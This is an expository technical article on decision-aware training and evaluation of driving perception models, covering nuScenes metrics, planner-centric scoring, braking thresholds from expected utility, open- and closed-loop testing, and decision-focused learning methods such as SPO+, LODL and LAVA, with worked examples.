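# Decision-aware training and evaluation of perception models

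## Why an accurate perception model can still lead to bad decisions

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Engineers usually train and score such a model by how closely its description matches the actual scene. Decision-aware methods instead train and score it by how its errors affect the action that follows. They give little weight to an error that leaves the action unchanged, and much more to one that makes a car brake hard on an empty road or drive on when someone is standing in its path. The idea applies wherever a prediction feeds a decision, and automated driving is an unusually concrete example.

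### From sensor data to steering

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a pipeline of separately built parts. Perception produces a description of the current scene, and prediction adds where other road users may go over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses an action or path from that description, passes a path to a controller, which turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

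In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline of this kind in the driving simulator CARLA. Their detector takes a cloud of points from a LiDAR, a rotating laser range sensor, and outputs oriented boxes around the road users. A tracker links the boxes over time and estimates each object's speed from how far the centre of its box moved between the last two time steps. A neural planner called PlanT turns the tracked boxes into waypoints, which are positions for the car to drive through, without a separate prediction module. The planner gets the lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, but its only information about everything else on the road comes from the tracked boxes.

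The planner cannot account for objects that the detector or tracker filters out. The detector discards any box with a confidence below 0.3, and the tracker passes on only objects that it has followed for four consecutive frames.

Guan and colleagues say the modular design gives each part a clear technical objective and makes failures fairly easy to interpret. They also call its interfaces brittle, because a perception module may do well on detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Their survey covers the main alternative, end-to-end driving, in which engineers train the system to improve its final path or controls. Many of those systems still produce object lists or maps of occupied space internally, so engineers still have to decide what perception should get right.

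### Scoring a detector

The standard scores come from benchmarks, and the most important one here is *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019). It contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with a hand-drawn 3D box around each object twice per second. These annotations are the ground truth, the description of each scene that counts as correct.

Scoring begins by matching reported objects with annotated ones. Two objects match if they have the same class and their centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground. A reported object without a match is a false positive, and an annotated object without a match is a false negative. Other benchmarks require the two objects' boxes to overlap by a given share. Caesar and colleagues preferred distance because pedestrians and bicycles have such small footprints that a slight position error leaves no overlap.

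Every report carries a confidence, and moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other: a lower cut-off finds more objects and admits more phantoms. Precision is the share of reports that match something real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which nuScenes computes without the noisy region where either falls below 10%. Averaging AP over ten object classes $c$ and four matching distances $d$ (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), forty values in all, gives the mean average precision:

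$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{c=1}^{10}\bigl[\text{AP}(c,\,0.5) + \text{AP}(c,\,1) + \text{AP}(c,\,2) + \text{AP}(c,\,4)\bigr]$$

This number doesn't measure whether the model gets a detected car's speed or heading right. So Caesar and colleagues defined the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines it with five errors $e_k$, measured only on matched objects: position, size, heading, velocity, and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing.

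$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

Half of the score therefore depends on finding objects and half on describing them well. Comparing two detectors from the original nuScenes results, PointPillars (which uses LiDAR) and MonoDIS (which uses only camera images), shows how the second half affects the score.

| | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
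| --- | --- | --- |
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Size error (1 − overlap) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error | 0.50 rad | 0.55 rad |
| Velocity error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| Attribute error (1 − accuracy) | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |

Under the formula, velocity accounts for 6.8 of the 6.9 points between them, and the differences in the other four errors nearly cancel out. The formula also caps each error at 1, so MonoDIS gets no credit for velocity with an error of 1.55 m/s, just as it would get none if the error were 10 m/s.

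The two detectors' nearly equal mAP also hides large differences between classes. PointPillars reached an AP of 68.4% on cars against 47.8% for MonoDIS, but on bicycles it reached only 1.1% against 24.5%, so it hardly detects them at all. Because mAP gives every class the same weight, a gain on traffic cones can offset a loss on bicycles.

Both scores remain in use. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out the same protocol and formula. The formula has no term for harm, but some readers treat the scores as more than measures of accuracy. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists NDS as a metric that "directly supports 'Safety'" because detecting objects is critical for preventing harm.

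### Two phantoms

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) compares two hypothetical detectors. One always reports a phantom car directly ahead, and the other always reports one 30 metres behind. Both get roughly the same mAP, because the matching step treats each phantom as a report with no annotated object near it. The metric uses the self-driving car's position only to exclude objects beyond a range limit set for each class. On the road, the first phantom can cause an emergency stop, while the second will usually have no effect.

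Typical error metrics also count misses equally when their consequences differ. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (Rieken and Maurer, 2020) gives the example of an emergency braking system, for which missing a nearby pedestrian stepping into the road is far worse than missing an object much farther away.

Good detectors make such mistakes. The best entry in the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge, from Megvii, had an mAP of 52.8% and an NDS of 63.3%, well clear of both detectors in the table. Philion and colleagues searched its output with a planner-centric metric, a score computed from how a planner's output changes when perception replaces ground truth. The worst moment they found was a phantom right in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be rolling backwards. Given the true objects, their planner continued forward; given Megvii's,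 it expected to stop. (No car was on the road at the time: the planner was working from recordings.)

Philion and colleagues concede that mAP's equal treatment of detections is defensible when nobody knows what the detector is for, because any unequal weighting would then be hard to justify. A false detection behind the car can also do harm. When Rieken and Maurer evaluate lane changes, they count up to two vehicles behind the car in each lane as relevant, because a car changing lanes needs a gap. Weights that suit a car keeping its lane could therefore be wrong ten seconds later, when the same car changes lanes.

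### When to brake

How much a perception error matters depends on how the planner compares outcomes. It does this with a utility function, or cost function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as a collision or a hard stop. Suppose a car can brake or keep going when there may be an obstacle ahead. Braking carries a penalty of 5 whether or not the obstacle is there, because it annoys the passengers and delays the trip, but it always prevents a collision. Hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 100.

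| | Obstacle ahead | Road clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 5 | 5 |
| Drive on | 100 | 0 |

The car does not know which column it is in. Perception gives it a probability $p$ that there is an obstacle. The usual rule is to choose by expected utility, which *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (2013) defines for a plan as the average of its utility over the possible worlds, each weighted by its probability. Driving on has an expected cost of $100p$, and braking costs 5. So the car should brake when

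$$100p > 5, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.05.$$

The threshold is the loss from braking, here 5, divided by the loss from a hit. If the loss from a hit is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.005. Suppose the perception model outputs $p = 0.02$ for a scene. If the loss from a hit is 100, driving on has an expected loss of 2, so the car should carry on. If the loss from a hit is 1,000, the expected loss is 20, so the car should brake, even though the model's output is the same.

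The example also shows how a more accurate model can produce the worse decision. Suppose that 6% of scenes of a certain kind contain an obstacle. One model estimates the probability at 0.04, and another at 0.30. The first estimate is much more accurate, but it falls below the braking threshold of 0.05, so the car drives on, with an expected loss of 6. The second estimate is five times too high, but it makes the car brake, with a loss of only 5. If the loss from a hit were 1,000, the car would brake on either estimate, so which errors matter depends on the utility function as well as on the road.

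The two kinds of mistake also differ greatly in regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best action available had the truth been known. Braking for a phantom obstacle has a regret of 5, while driving into a real one has a regret of 95. If a collision has a loss of 1,000, the figures are 5 and 995. mAP does not account for either of these ratios.

Schreier and colleagues used a confidence cut-off of 0.3. If the same cut-off filtered this planner's input, and confidence were a calibrated probability, an obstacle with a probability of 0.2 would never reach the planner. The car would drive on with an expected loss of 20, when braking would have given a loss of 5. A cut-off of 0.3 would suit a planner for which a needless stop has a loss of 30 and a hit has a loss of 100.

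Real planners choose among many more than two actions, and braking does not always prevent a collision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) applies the same logic to the general case by modelling the planner as a maximiser of expected utility and separating the part of a perception error that affects the choice between actions from the rest. Other planners have no explicit utilities to inspect. Philion and colleagues trained theirs to predict the paths that vehicles had taken in the nuScenes recordings, so any trade-off it makes between collisions and hard stops is implicit in how those vehicles were driven.

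### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Whether a changed decision causes harm depends on what happens next. The two main ways of testing differ in whether the system's decisions can affect later events. Open-loop evaluation scores outputs on recorded data. Closed-loop evaluation lets the system drive, usually in a simulator, and *DriveCritic* (2025) notes that the agent's actions then influence the later states of the environment.

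Suppose a phantom makes the planner call for a hard stop. In an open-loop test, the evaluator records one bad plan, and the next frame still comes from the recorded drive, in which the human driver kept moving. In a closed-loop test, the car stops, so the next sensor reading comes from a stationary car. The phantom may then vanish or persist, and in a simulator with reactive traffic the vehicle behind has to respond. *LaWanle* (2026) similarly points out that even the second version of NAVSIM, a recent benchmark built on recorded drives, never gives a model a view that the model's own plan produced, although this version adds views from near the human driver's path.

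Open-loop testing is attractive because it is fast. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute their offline metrics, but three days to test a single detector in simulation.

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" are not always used consistently. Rieken and Maurer call their method "closed-loop" because it includes the planning software in the evaluation, but they run it on recordings, so the planner's actions can't change what the sensors record next. Under the definitions used here, this is an open-loop test that includes a planner.

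There is good reason to distrust the simplest open-loop score for planners, the distance between the planned path and the one the human took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, and with seven systems, −0.36 is indistinguishable from chance. NAVSIM's own score, which checks whether plans avoid collisions, stay on the road and make progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Because the samples are small and the figures come from other people's papers, the contrast between the two scores is safer to rely on than the exact values.

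*ContinualDrive* (2026) shows how this can mislead someone deciding whether to release an update. The benchmark includes twelve training runs that update the planner PlanTF. Ranking the runs by path error put them in roughly the right order. But two versions of a release test based on path error each approved six of the twelve updates, and every approved planner scored below the original on every closed-loop measure. The drop was statistically detectable for three of them.

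Closed-loop scores are the better evidence about driving, but they also contain a utility function. The driving score that Wang and colleagues describe multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and, under one of its two protocols, 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Under that protocol, driving too slowly twice multiplies the score by 0.49, a slightly larger reduction than for hitting a pedestrian once.

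Work on decision-aware perception therefore raises two questions. The first is whether tuning perception to decisions makes the whole system safer when it is driving and its actions affect what happens next. The second is whether rewarding a perception model for good braking decisions makes the penalty for a collision part of what the model reports as being on the road. In the braking example, perception supplies only a probability, and the penalty of 100 or 1,000 is set in the planner, where an engineer or a regulator can read it and dispute it.

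## Training a predictor on the cost of the decision it leads to

The planner in the braking example receives a prediction and picks the action that would have the lowest cost if the prediction were correct. Operations researchers call this predict-then-optimize and use it to choose delivery routes, power schedules and share portfolios, with an optimization solver in place of the planner. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor to lower the cost of the solver's decision.

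### Decision loss and regret

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, survey the field and set the problem up as follows, with slightly different symbols. The model receives an input $z$, which could be a weather report or a camera image. It outputs an estimate $\hat c$ of a vector of costs $c$ that nobody knows when the decision has to be made. The solver then returns

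$$w^*(\hat c) = \arg\min_{w \in F}\ \hat c^\top w,$$

where $F$ is the set of allowed decisions. In the braking example there are two, $w = (1, 0)$ for braking and $w = (0, 1)$ for driving on. The predicted costs are $\hat c = (5, x)$, where $x$, the predicted cost of driving on, is 100 times the predicted probability of an obstacle.

In these symbols, regret and the decision loss, which is the true cost of the decision that the prediction leads to, are

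$$\text{decision loss} = c^\top w^*(\hat c), \qquad \text{regret} = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

The subtracted term does not depend on the model, so minimising one also minimises the other. Suppose the true risk is again 0.06, so braking is the better action.

| Estimated risk | Predicted cost of driving on | Action | True cost | Regret | Squared error of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
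| 0.04 | 4 | Drive on | 6 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 0.50 | 50 | Brake | 5 | 0 | 0.1936 |

The estimate of 0.50 has 484 times the squared error of the other estimate but no regret. The direction of an error matters too. Mandi and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can take only one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predicting values of 1.5 and 3 has the same squared error as predicting 2.5 and 2, but the second prediction leads the buyer to take the less valuable item.

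The table uses 0.06 as the true risk, but in a recorded scene an obstacle was either there or not. Driving on has a regret of 95 if there was an obstacle, and braking has a regret of 5 if there wasn't. Over many scenes, the average regret is 0.06 × 95 = 5.7 for driving on and 0.94 × 5 = 4.7 for braking, so the difference is again 1. Liu (2026), in a tutorial also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the general reason: when the objective is linear in the unknown costs, the best decision depends only on their mean.

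### The zero-gradient problem

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight $\omega$, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For a decision loss $L$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\omega} = \frac{dL}{dw^*}\cdot\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}\cdot\frac{d\hat c}{d\omega}.$$

Standard software handles the outer two factors. The difficulty is in the middle factor, which describes how the decision changes when the predicted costs change slightly.

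In the braking example, regret is 1 for every $x$ below 5 and 0 for every $x$ above it. If the prediction rises from 4 to 4.01, the car still drives on and regret stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 4$ is zero, so training doesn't change the weights even though the decision is wrong. At $x = 5$, regret jumps from 1 to 0 and has no derivative.

Problems with many more options behave the same way. A linear program, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, always has an optimal solution at one of the finitely many corners of the allowed region. A small change in the costs either leaves the solution at the same corner or makes it jump to another. Mandi and colleagues conclude that the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the remaining points. This affects shortest paths, matchings and knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit a capacity).

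The decision loss is also slow to compute, because the training program has to solve the optimization problem for every example on every pass through the data. Some methods avoid gradients, for instance by searching over the parameters of a simple model, but perception models are mostly neural networks, which are usually trained with gradients. Most research has therefore tried to find a useful gradient for the decision loss.

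### Differentiating through a smoothed optimizer

Some optimization problems have solutions that change smoothly with their costs. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) introduced a neural network layer that solves a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The program's solution satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. OptNet differentiates these equations with respect to the costs to get a linear system whose solution is the missing factor $dw^*/d\hat c$.

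This doesn't help directly with a linear objective, because the exact derivative there is zero. Mandi and colleagues describe a fix by Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, who add a quadratic term to the objective during training and remove it afterwards. For the braking example, let $b$ be the share of braking in a mixture of the two actions. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{0 \le b \le 1}\ 5b + x(1-b) + \mu\left[b^2 + (1-b)^2\right],$$

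where $\mu$ sets the amount of smoothing. Its solution is

$$b = \frac12 + \frac{x-5}{4\mu},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $x = 4$, the optimizer returns 25% braking. The regret, $1 - b$, is 0.75, and it falls by 0.025 if $x$ rises by 0.1. Gradient descent can now correct the mistake.

But it can do so only if $x$ is between 3 and 7, because outside that range $b$ stays at 0 or 1 and the gradient is zero again. A larger $\mu$ widens the range, but it also flattens the slope and makes the training problem less like the one the car has to solve.

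Estimates of the extra computation differ. Amos and Kolter report that their solver supplies gradients with almost no computation beyond solving the problem. In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the gradient step took longer than solving the problem in their experiments. The amount probably depends on the problem and the software.

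### Perturbing the predicted costs

It is also possible to leave the solver alone and add random noise to its input. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, solve the problem for several noisy copies of the prediction and average the decisions:

$$\bar w_\epsilon(\hat c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w^*\!\left(\hat c + \epsilon\,\eta^{(m)}\right).$$

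Here $\eta^{(m)}$ is a random vector and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. The expected value of this average changes smoothly with $\hat c$, and its derivative can be estimated from the same $M$ solutions. The method treats the solver as a black box, so a planner that takes in costs and returns a decision can be used without rewriting, whereas a smoothed optimizer requires access to the planner's equations.

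When $x = 4$, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the predicted cost of driving on raises it above 5 in about 16% of draws. The averaged decision is then 16% braking, and the expected regret is 0.84. A slightly higher $x$ would put more of the draws above 5, so the loss has a nonzero slope.

At $x = 1$, only about 3 draws in 100,000 lead to braking, so a gradient estimated from a hundred draws would be almost pure noise. Tripling the standard deviation raises the share to 9% but blurs the decision more. Mandi and colleagues also point out that very weak noise makes the gradient estimates unstable.

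Pogančić, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, replace the random draws with one deliberate change. They solve the problem at $\hat c$, shift the costs in a direction that makes bad choices look more expensive, and solve it again. The difference between the two decisions, divided by the size of the shift $\lambda$, serves as the gradient:

$$\frac{dL}{d\hat c} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[w^*\!\left(\hat c + \lambda\,\frac{dL}{dw}\right) - w^*(\hat c)\right].$$

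For the decision loss in the braking example, $dL/dw$ is the true cost vector $(5, 6)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the costs move from $(5, 4)$ to $(15, 16)$ and the decision switches to braking. The gradient for $x$ is then −0.5, so training increases $x$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the costs move only to $(7.5, 7)$, the car still drives on, and the gradient is zero. $\lambda$ therefore needs tuning, as $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ do.

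### SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, keep the solver exact and change the loss. Their name for regret with linear costs is the SPO loss, and they replace it in training with a convex function that is never smaller, called SPO+:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in F}\left\{c^\top w - 2\hat c^\top w\right\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

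In the braking example $c = (5, 6)$ and the best decision is to brake, so the last two terms are $2 \times 5 - 5 = 5$. The maximum compares braking, $5 - 10 = -5$, with driving on, $6 - 2x$. Together they give

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max(-5,\ 6 - 2x) + 5 = \max(0,\ 11 - 2x).$$

The loss is 3 at $x = 4$, falls with a slope of −2 to zero at $x = 5.5$, and stays at zero for larger predictions, even $x = 50$. Just below $x = 5$ the regret is 1, and the line $11 - 2x$ equals 1 at $x = 5$, so it touches the corner of the step. Between 5 and 5.5 the car already brakes but the loss is still positive, which creates a small safety margin above the threshold. Above 5.5 the loss does not correct overestimates, whereas squared error would pull a prediction of 50 back towards 6.

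For a neural network, the training program only needs a slope, and the formula provides one in general:

$$2\left[w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\right].$$

The best decision $w^*(c)$ can be computed once in advance, so each update takes one more call to the solver. At $x = 4$, the modified costs $2\hat c - c$ are $(5, 2)$, so the solver returns the decision to drive on, and the slope with respect to $x$ is −2, as before.

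Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is statistically consistent with regret under what they call mild conditions, meaning that a predictor that minimises average SPO+ over the data also minimises average regret. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) adds bounds on how much regret remains when SPO+ is only close to its minimum. SPO+ is still in use. For example, *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) adopts it because regret is too hard to optimise directly.

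The conditions matter a great deal for braking. Suppose the training labels are actual outcomes, so that the true cost of driving on is 100 in the 6% of scenes with an obstacle and 0 in the others. SPO+ is then $\max(0, 105 - 2x)$ for a scene with an obstacle and $\max(0, 2x - 5)$ for a clear one. If the model can't tell the scenes apart, it has to give them all the same $x$, and the average loss is

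$$0.06\,\max(0,\ 105 - 2x) + 0.94\,\max(0,\ 2x - 5).$$

This is lowest at $x = 2.5$, so the car drives on and incurs an expected cost of 6 instead of 5. This happens because, for $x$ between 2.5 and 52.5, every scene contributes a slope of the same size, whether the wrong action has a regret of 95 or 5. With a model trained this way, the car brakes only if more than half of the scenes contain an obstacle, although the right threshold is 5%. Raising the loss for a hit to 1,000 makes no difference.

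Training with squared error on the same labels would converge to the mean, $x = 6$, and the car would brake. Training on the decision loss through a smoothed or randomly perturbed optimizer also gives the right direction here, because the decision loss is linear in the true costs and therefore averages correctly. This is a toy calculation, but rare, severe losses are typical of driving. Using SPO+ there would require labels that already average the costs over similar scenes.

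### Learning the loss

All these methods rely on someone designing a substitute for the decision loss or for the optimizer. Shah and colleagues fit the substitute from data and call the result a locally optimized decision loss, or LODL. For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Sample many possible predictions near the true label.
2. Solve the optimization problem for each of them and record the decision loss.
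3. Fit a simple convex function to the recorded losses, with its minimum at the label.
4. Train the predictor on the fitted functions, without calling the solver again.

The simplest fitted function is a squared error with its own weight for each predicted quantity. A "directed" version has separate weights for overestimates and underestimates. In the braking example, the label is 6. Suppose the samples are $x$ = 4, 4.5, 5.5, 7 and 8, with regrets of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A least-squares fit gives overestimates a weight of 0 and underestimates a weight of about 0.30, so the learned loss is $0.30\,(x - 6)^2$ below 6 and zero above it. If all the samples had fallen between 5 and 7, every regret would have been zero and the learned loss would have been zero everywhere.

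The slope of each loss shows how training would change a prediction that is slightly too low, far too low or far too high. A negative slope means that training increases $x$.

| Training loss | Slope at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 4$ | Slope at $x = 50$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | −10 | −4 | 88 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed optimizer, $\mu = 1$ | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 1 | −0.0001 | −0.24 | 0 |
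| SPO+ | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Directed LODL, fitted as above | −3.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Shah and colleagues tested several forms of fitted loss function on a scale where 0 is a random decision and 1 is the best one. In one task, the solver picks one of 50 resources, and the predictor must approximate a cubic relation with a straight line. A weighted squared error scored −0.93, and the directed version scored 0.96. In another task, choosing two of five websites for an advertisement, the directed version scored 0.53 and the undirected one scored 0.58. A function that also penalises combinations of errors scored 0.93 on that task, compared with 0.85 for a hand-built smoothing of the problem.

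The third task, dividing money among 50 stocks, is already a smooth problem. Differentiating through it directly scored 0.35, slightly ahead of the best LODL at 0.33. When Shah and colleagues used a small neural network as the loss, which does not guarantee convexity, the score fell to −0.11.

LODL still calls the solver, but it does so before training the predictor. In the timing experiment on the advertising task, Shah and colleagues used 5,000 samples to fit each loss and then trained the predictor for 500 steps. This took ten times as many solutions per example as solving at every training step would. The samples are independent, though, so the solver can run on them in parallel, and with more than 20 cores LODL could be faster than solving at every step. Engineers can also reuse the fitted losses to train other predictors.

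A less obvious weakness is the assumption that predictions will land near the labels. Shah and colleagues found that the quality of the final decisions depended on the fit at the points the trained model actually predicted, which are unknown when the sampling takes place. A close fit around the labels was a poor guide to decision quality.

### Shortest paths from images

The input in most of these experiments is a short list of numbers. Pogančić and colleagues built a benchmark closer to perception, with images as input. They generated 10,000 training images of terrain maps from the tiles of the computer game Warcraft II, in grids from 12 × 12 to 30 × 30. The cost of crossing a tile depends on its terrain, and the task is to find the lowest-cost path from the top left corner to the bottom right.

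A neural network looks at the image and outputs a cost for every tile. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard exact method for shortest paths, then finds the path with the lowest total cost. The loss is the number of grid positions at which this path differs from the correct one, and the perturbation method carries the gradient back through Dijkstra's algorithm to the network. The training label is only the correct path, so the network has to learn from the paths which terrain has a high cost.

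Pogančić and colleagues report high accuracy on new maps. ResNet18, a standard image network that they trained without the solver, failed to generalise even on the smallest grid. They counted a path as correct if it had the lowest possible total cost, since many maps have several such paths.

As in a driving pipeline, a perception model describes a scene and a fixed algorithm plans from the description. The path only loosely constrains the description. Doubling every tile cost leaves the cheapest path unchanged, so a network can plan perfectly with costs that are all wrong by the same factor. SPO+ would not work with these labels, because its formula needs the true costs.

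The maps differ greatly from real driving because they are clean, static and fully visible, and every path starts and ends in the same corners. According to Mandi and colleagues, almost all the methods they survey assume that the constraints are known and only the costs are uncertain. A missed pedestrian changes which paths are open, so to fit this framework, an engineer has to treat the pedestrian as a high cost on a path that remains available, as the braking example does.

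### Fewer calls to the solver

Two methods from 2025 reduce the cost of solving an optimization problem at every training step. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, use a basic fact about linear programs: a corner of the allowed region is optimal if none of the neighbouring corners is cheaper. Their method, LAVA, finds the neighbours of each correct solution before training starts. The loss then compares costs under the current prediction:

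$$\ell_{\text{LAVA}} = \sum_{w' \text{ next to } w^*(c)} \max\left(\hat c^\top w^*(c) - \hat c^\top w',\ -0.1\right).$$

Evaluating the loss takes only multiplication and addition. In the braking example with a true cost of 6, driving on is the only neighbour of braking, and the loss is $\max(5 - x, -0.1)$. Its slope is −1 until $x$ reaches 5.1.

Berden and colleagues compared LAVA with SPO+ and squared error, using linear predictors on a laptop-class processor. They report regret as a percentage of the total cost of the decisions.

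| | Random linear programs | Knapsack | Shortest path, 5 × 5 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 13.6%, under 0.1 s | 10.3%, under 0.1 s | 14.4%, under 0.1 s |
| SPO+ | 1.5%, 180 s | 8.2%, 303 s | 5.2%, 19 s |
| LAVA | 1.6%, 6 s | 8.6%, 10 s | 6.0%, 13 s |

LAVA was about 30 times faster than SPO+ on the random programs and the knapsack, with nearly the same regret. On shortest paths, it cut the time by less than a third, because many different sets of equations describe the same corner in that problem, which makes the neighbouring corners slow to find.

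LAVA needs only the best decision for each example, which helps when the true costs are missing. But it therefore gives a scene in which braking was better by 95 the same weight as one in which driving on was better by 5. With outcome labels, this causes the same trouble with rare collisions as SPO+ has. Two of the three benchmarks can't show this problem, because Berden and colleagues generated the costs for the random programs and the shortest paths without noise.

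*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) introduces the Dual-Guided Loss, which still uses the solver but calls it less often. The loss uses the solver's dual variables, which measure the value of slightly loosening each shared constraint. In a knapsack problem, the dual variable is the value of one more unit of capacity, and an item is worth taking if its value exceeds its weight times the dual variable. Once the dual variables are known, a smooth formula can evaluate each item separately during training. The solver solves the full problem again only every $U$ passes through the data, to update the dual variables.

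If one training step of the predictor takes time $T_M$ and one solution takes $T_O$, the average time per example is

$$T_M + T_O \ \text{ for SPO+}, \qquad T_M + \frac{T_O}{U} \ \text{ for the Dual-Guided Loss.}$$

With $U = 20$ and a solver 100 times slower than the predictor, that is 101 units of time against 6. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues tested the loss on matching and knapsack problems, where it reached low regret much sooner than SPO+ or a smoothed optimizer. On the larger instances, the smoothed optimizer did slightly better after roughly 100 times as much computation. The method applies only to problems in which the solver picks one option from each of several groups. The version used in practice includes a squared-error term to stabilise training.

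Neither paper tests image inputs, where the savings could be smaller because a perception network is far slower than the linear predictors they use. If the network and the solver took equally long, updating the prices every 20 passes would cut training time by a little less than half, from 2 units to 1.05.

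## When training on decisions beats training on accuracy

If a model gave the correct risk for every scene, the car would always take the better action, and the choice between the two kinds of training loss would not matter. Mandi and colleagues note that zero prediction error always means zero regret, but that no real model reaches zero error on every example. The training loss influences which examples the model gets wrong.

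More data reduces errors that come from having too few or too noisy examples. Other errors remain however much data there is, because no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Missing information is a different problem. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, no model can detect her, but a well-specified one would still give the correct probability that someone is there.

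Below, "accuracy training" means fitting predictions to the data by minimizing squared error or a similar measure, and "decision training" is short for decision-focused learning.

### A straight line for a curved risk

Let $z$ measure how far a pedestrian has moved towards the car's path, from 0 (well clear) to 1 (in the path). Suppose all values of $z$ are equally common and driving on leads to a collision with probability $z^2$. Braking has a loss of 5, as before, and a collision has a loss of 1,000, so the car should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.005, which happens when $z > \sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.071$.

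The model can only fit a straight line. With unlimited data, minimizing squared error gives the line $z - \tfrac16$, which does not reach 0.005 until $z = 0.172$. At $z = 0.15$, the true risk is 0.0225, so driving on has an expected loss of 22.5. The line predicts an impossible risk of −0.017, so the car drives on.

For decision training, it is enough that the line crosses 0.005 in the right place. Raising the same line by 0.101 achieves this.

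| | Fitted to squared error | Fitted to the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line | $z - 0.167$ | $z - 0.066$ |
| Car brakes from | $z = 0.172$ | $z = 0.071$ |
| Mean squared error | 0.0056 | 0.0157 |
| Average regret per scene | 1.06 | 0 |

The second line has nearly three times the squared error of the first but no regret. The first line's regret is 22% of the best possible policy's average loss of 4.76.

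If a hit has a loss of only 100, the gain almost disappears. The car should then brake from $z = 0.224$, and the squared-error line makes it brake from 0.217, with an average regret of 0.001. The line is just as misspecified as before, but it happens to be accurate near the new threshold.

Liu gives a similar example with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions $x$, such as the weather. A least-squares line fits well overall but puts the switch between routes at $x = 4$, when it should be at about $x = 1$. A line with a much worse fit puts the switch in the right place.

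### When the model is well specified

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that when the model is correct, training on decisions can do much worse than training on accuracy, even though it optimises the quantity that matters. The result applies to problems with linear costs and known constraints, and assumes that the true average costs lie within a model class of limited complexity.

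With no further assumptions, their bounds on expected regret shrink at the same rate for both approaches, roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples. The difference appears when near-ties between decisions are rare. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in expected cost between the best decision and the next best one in a given scene, and suppose that the share of scenes with a gap between 0 and $\delta$ shrinks at least as fast as $\delta^\alpha$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds become

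$$\text{accuracy training: } n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}}, \qquad \text{decision training: } n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}.$$

The faster rate also requires technical conditions, chiefly that a model with a small average error has a small error at almost every input. In the pedestrian example $\alpha = 1$, because the gap grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. With a well-specified model, regret would then shrink at a rate of $n^{-1}$ under accuracy training and $n^{-2/3}$ under decision training. Cutting regret to a tenth would take 10 times as much data with accuracy training and about 32 times as much with decision training. Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better than the slower rate if the only assumption is that the best policy is in its class.

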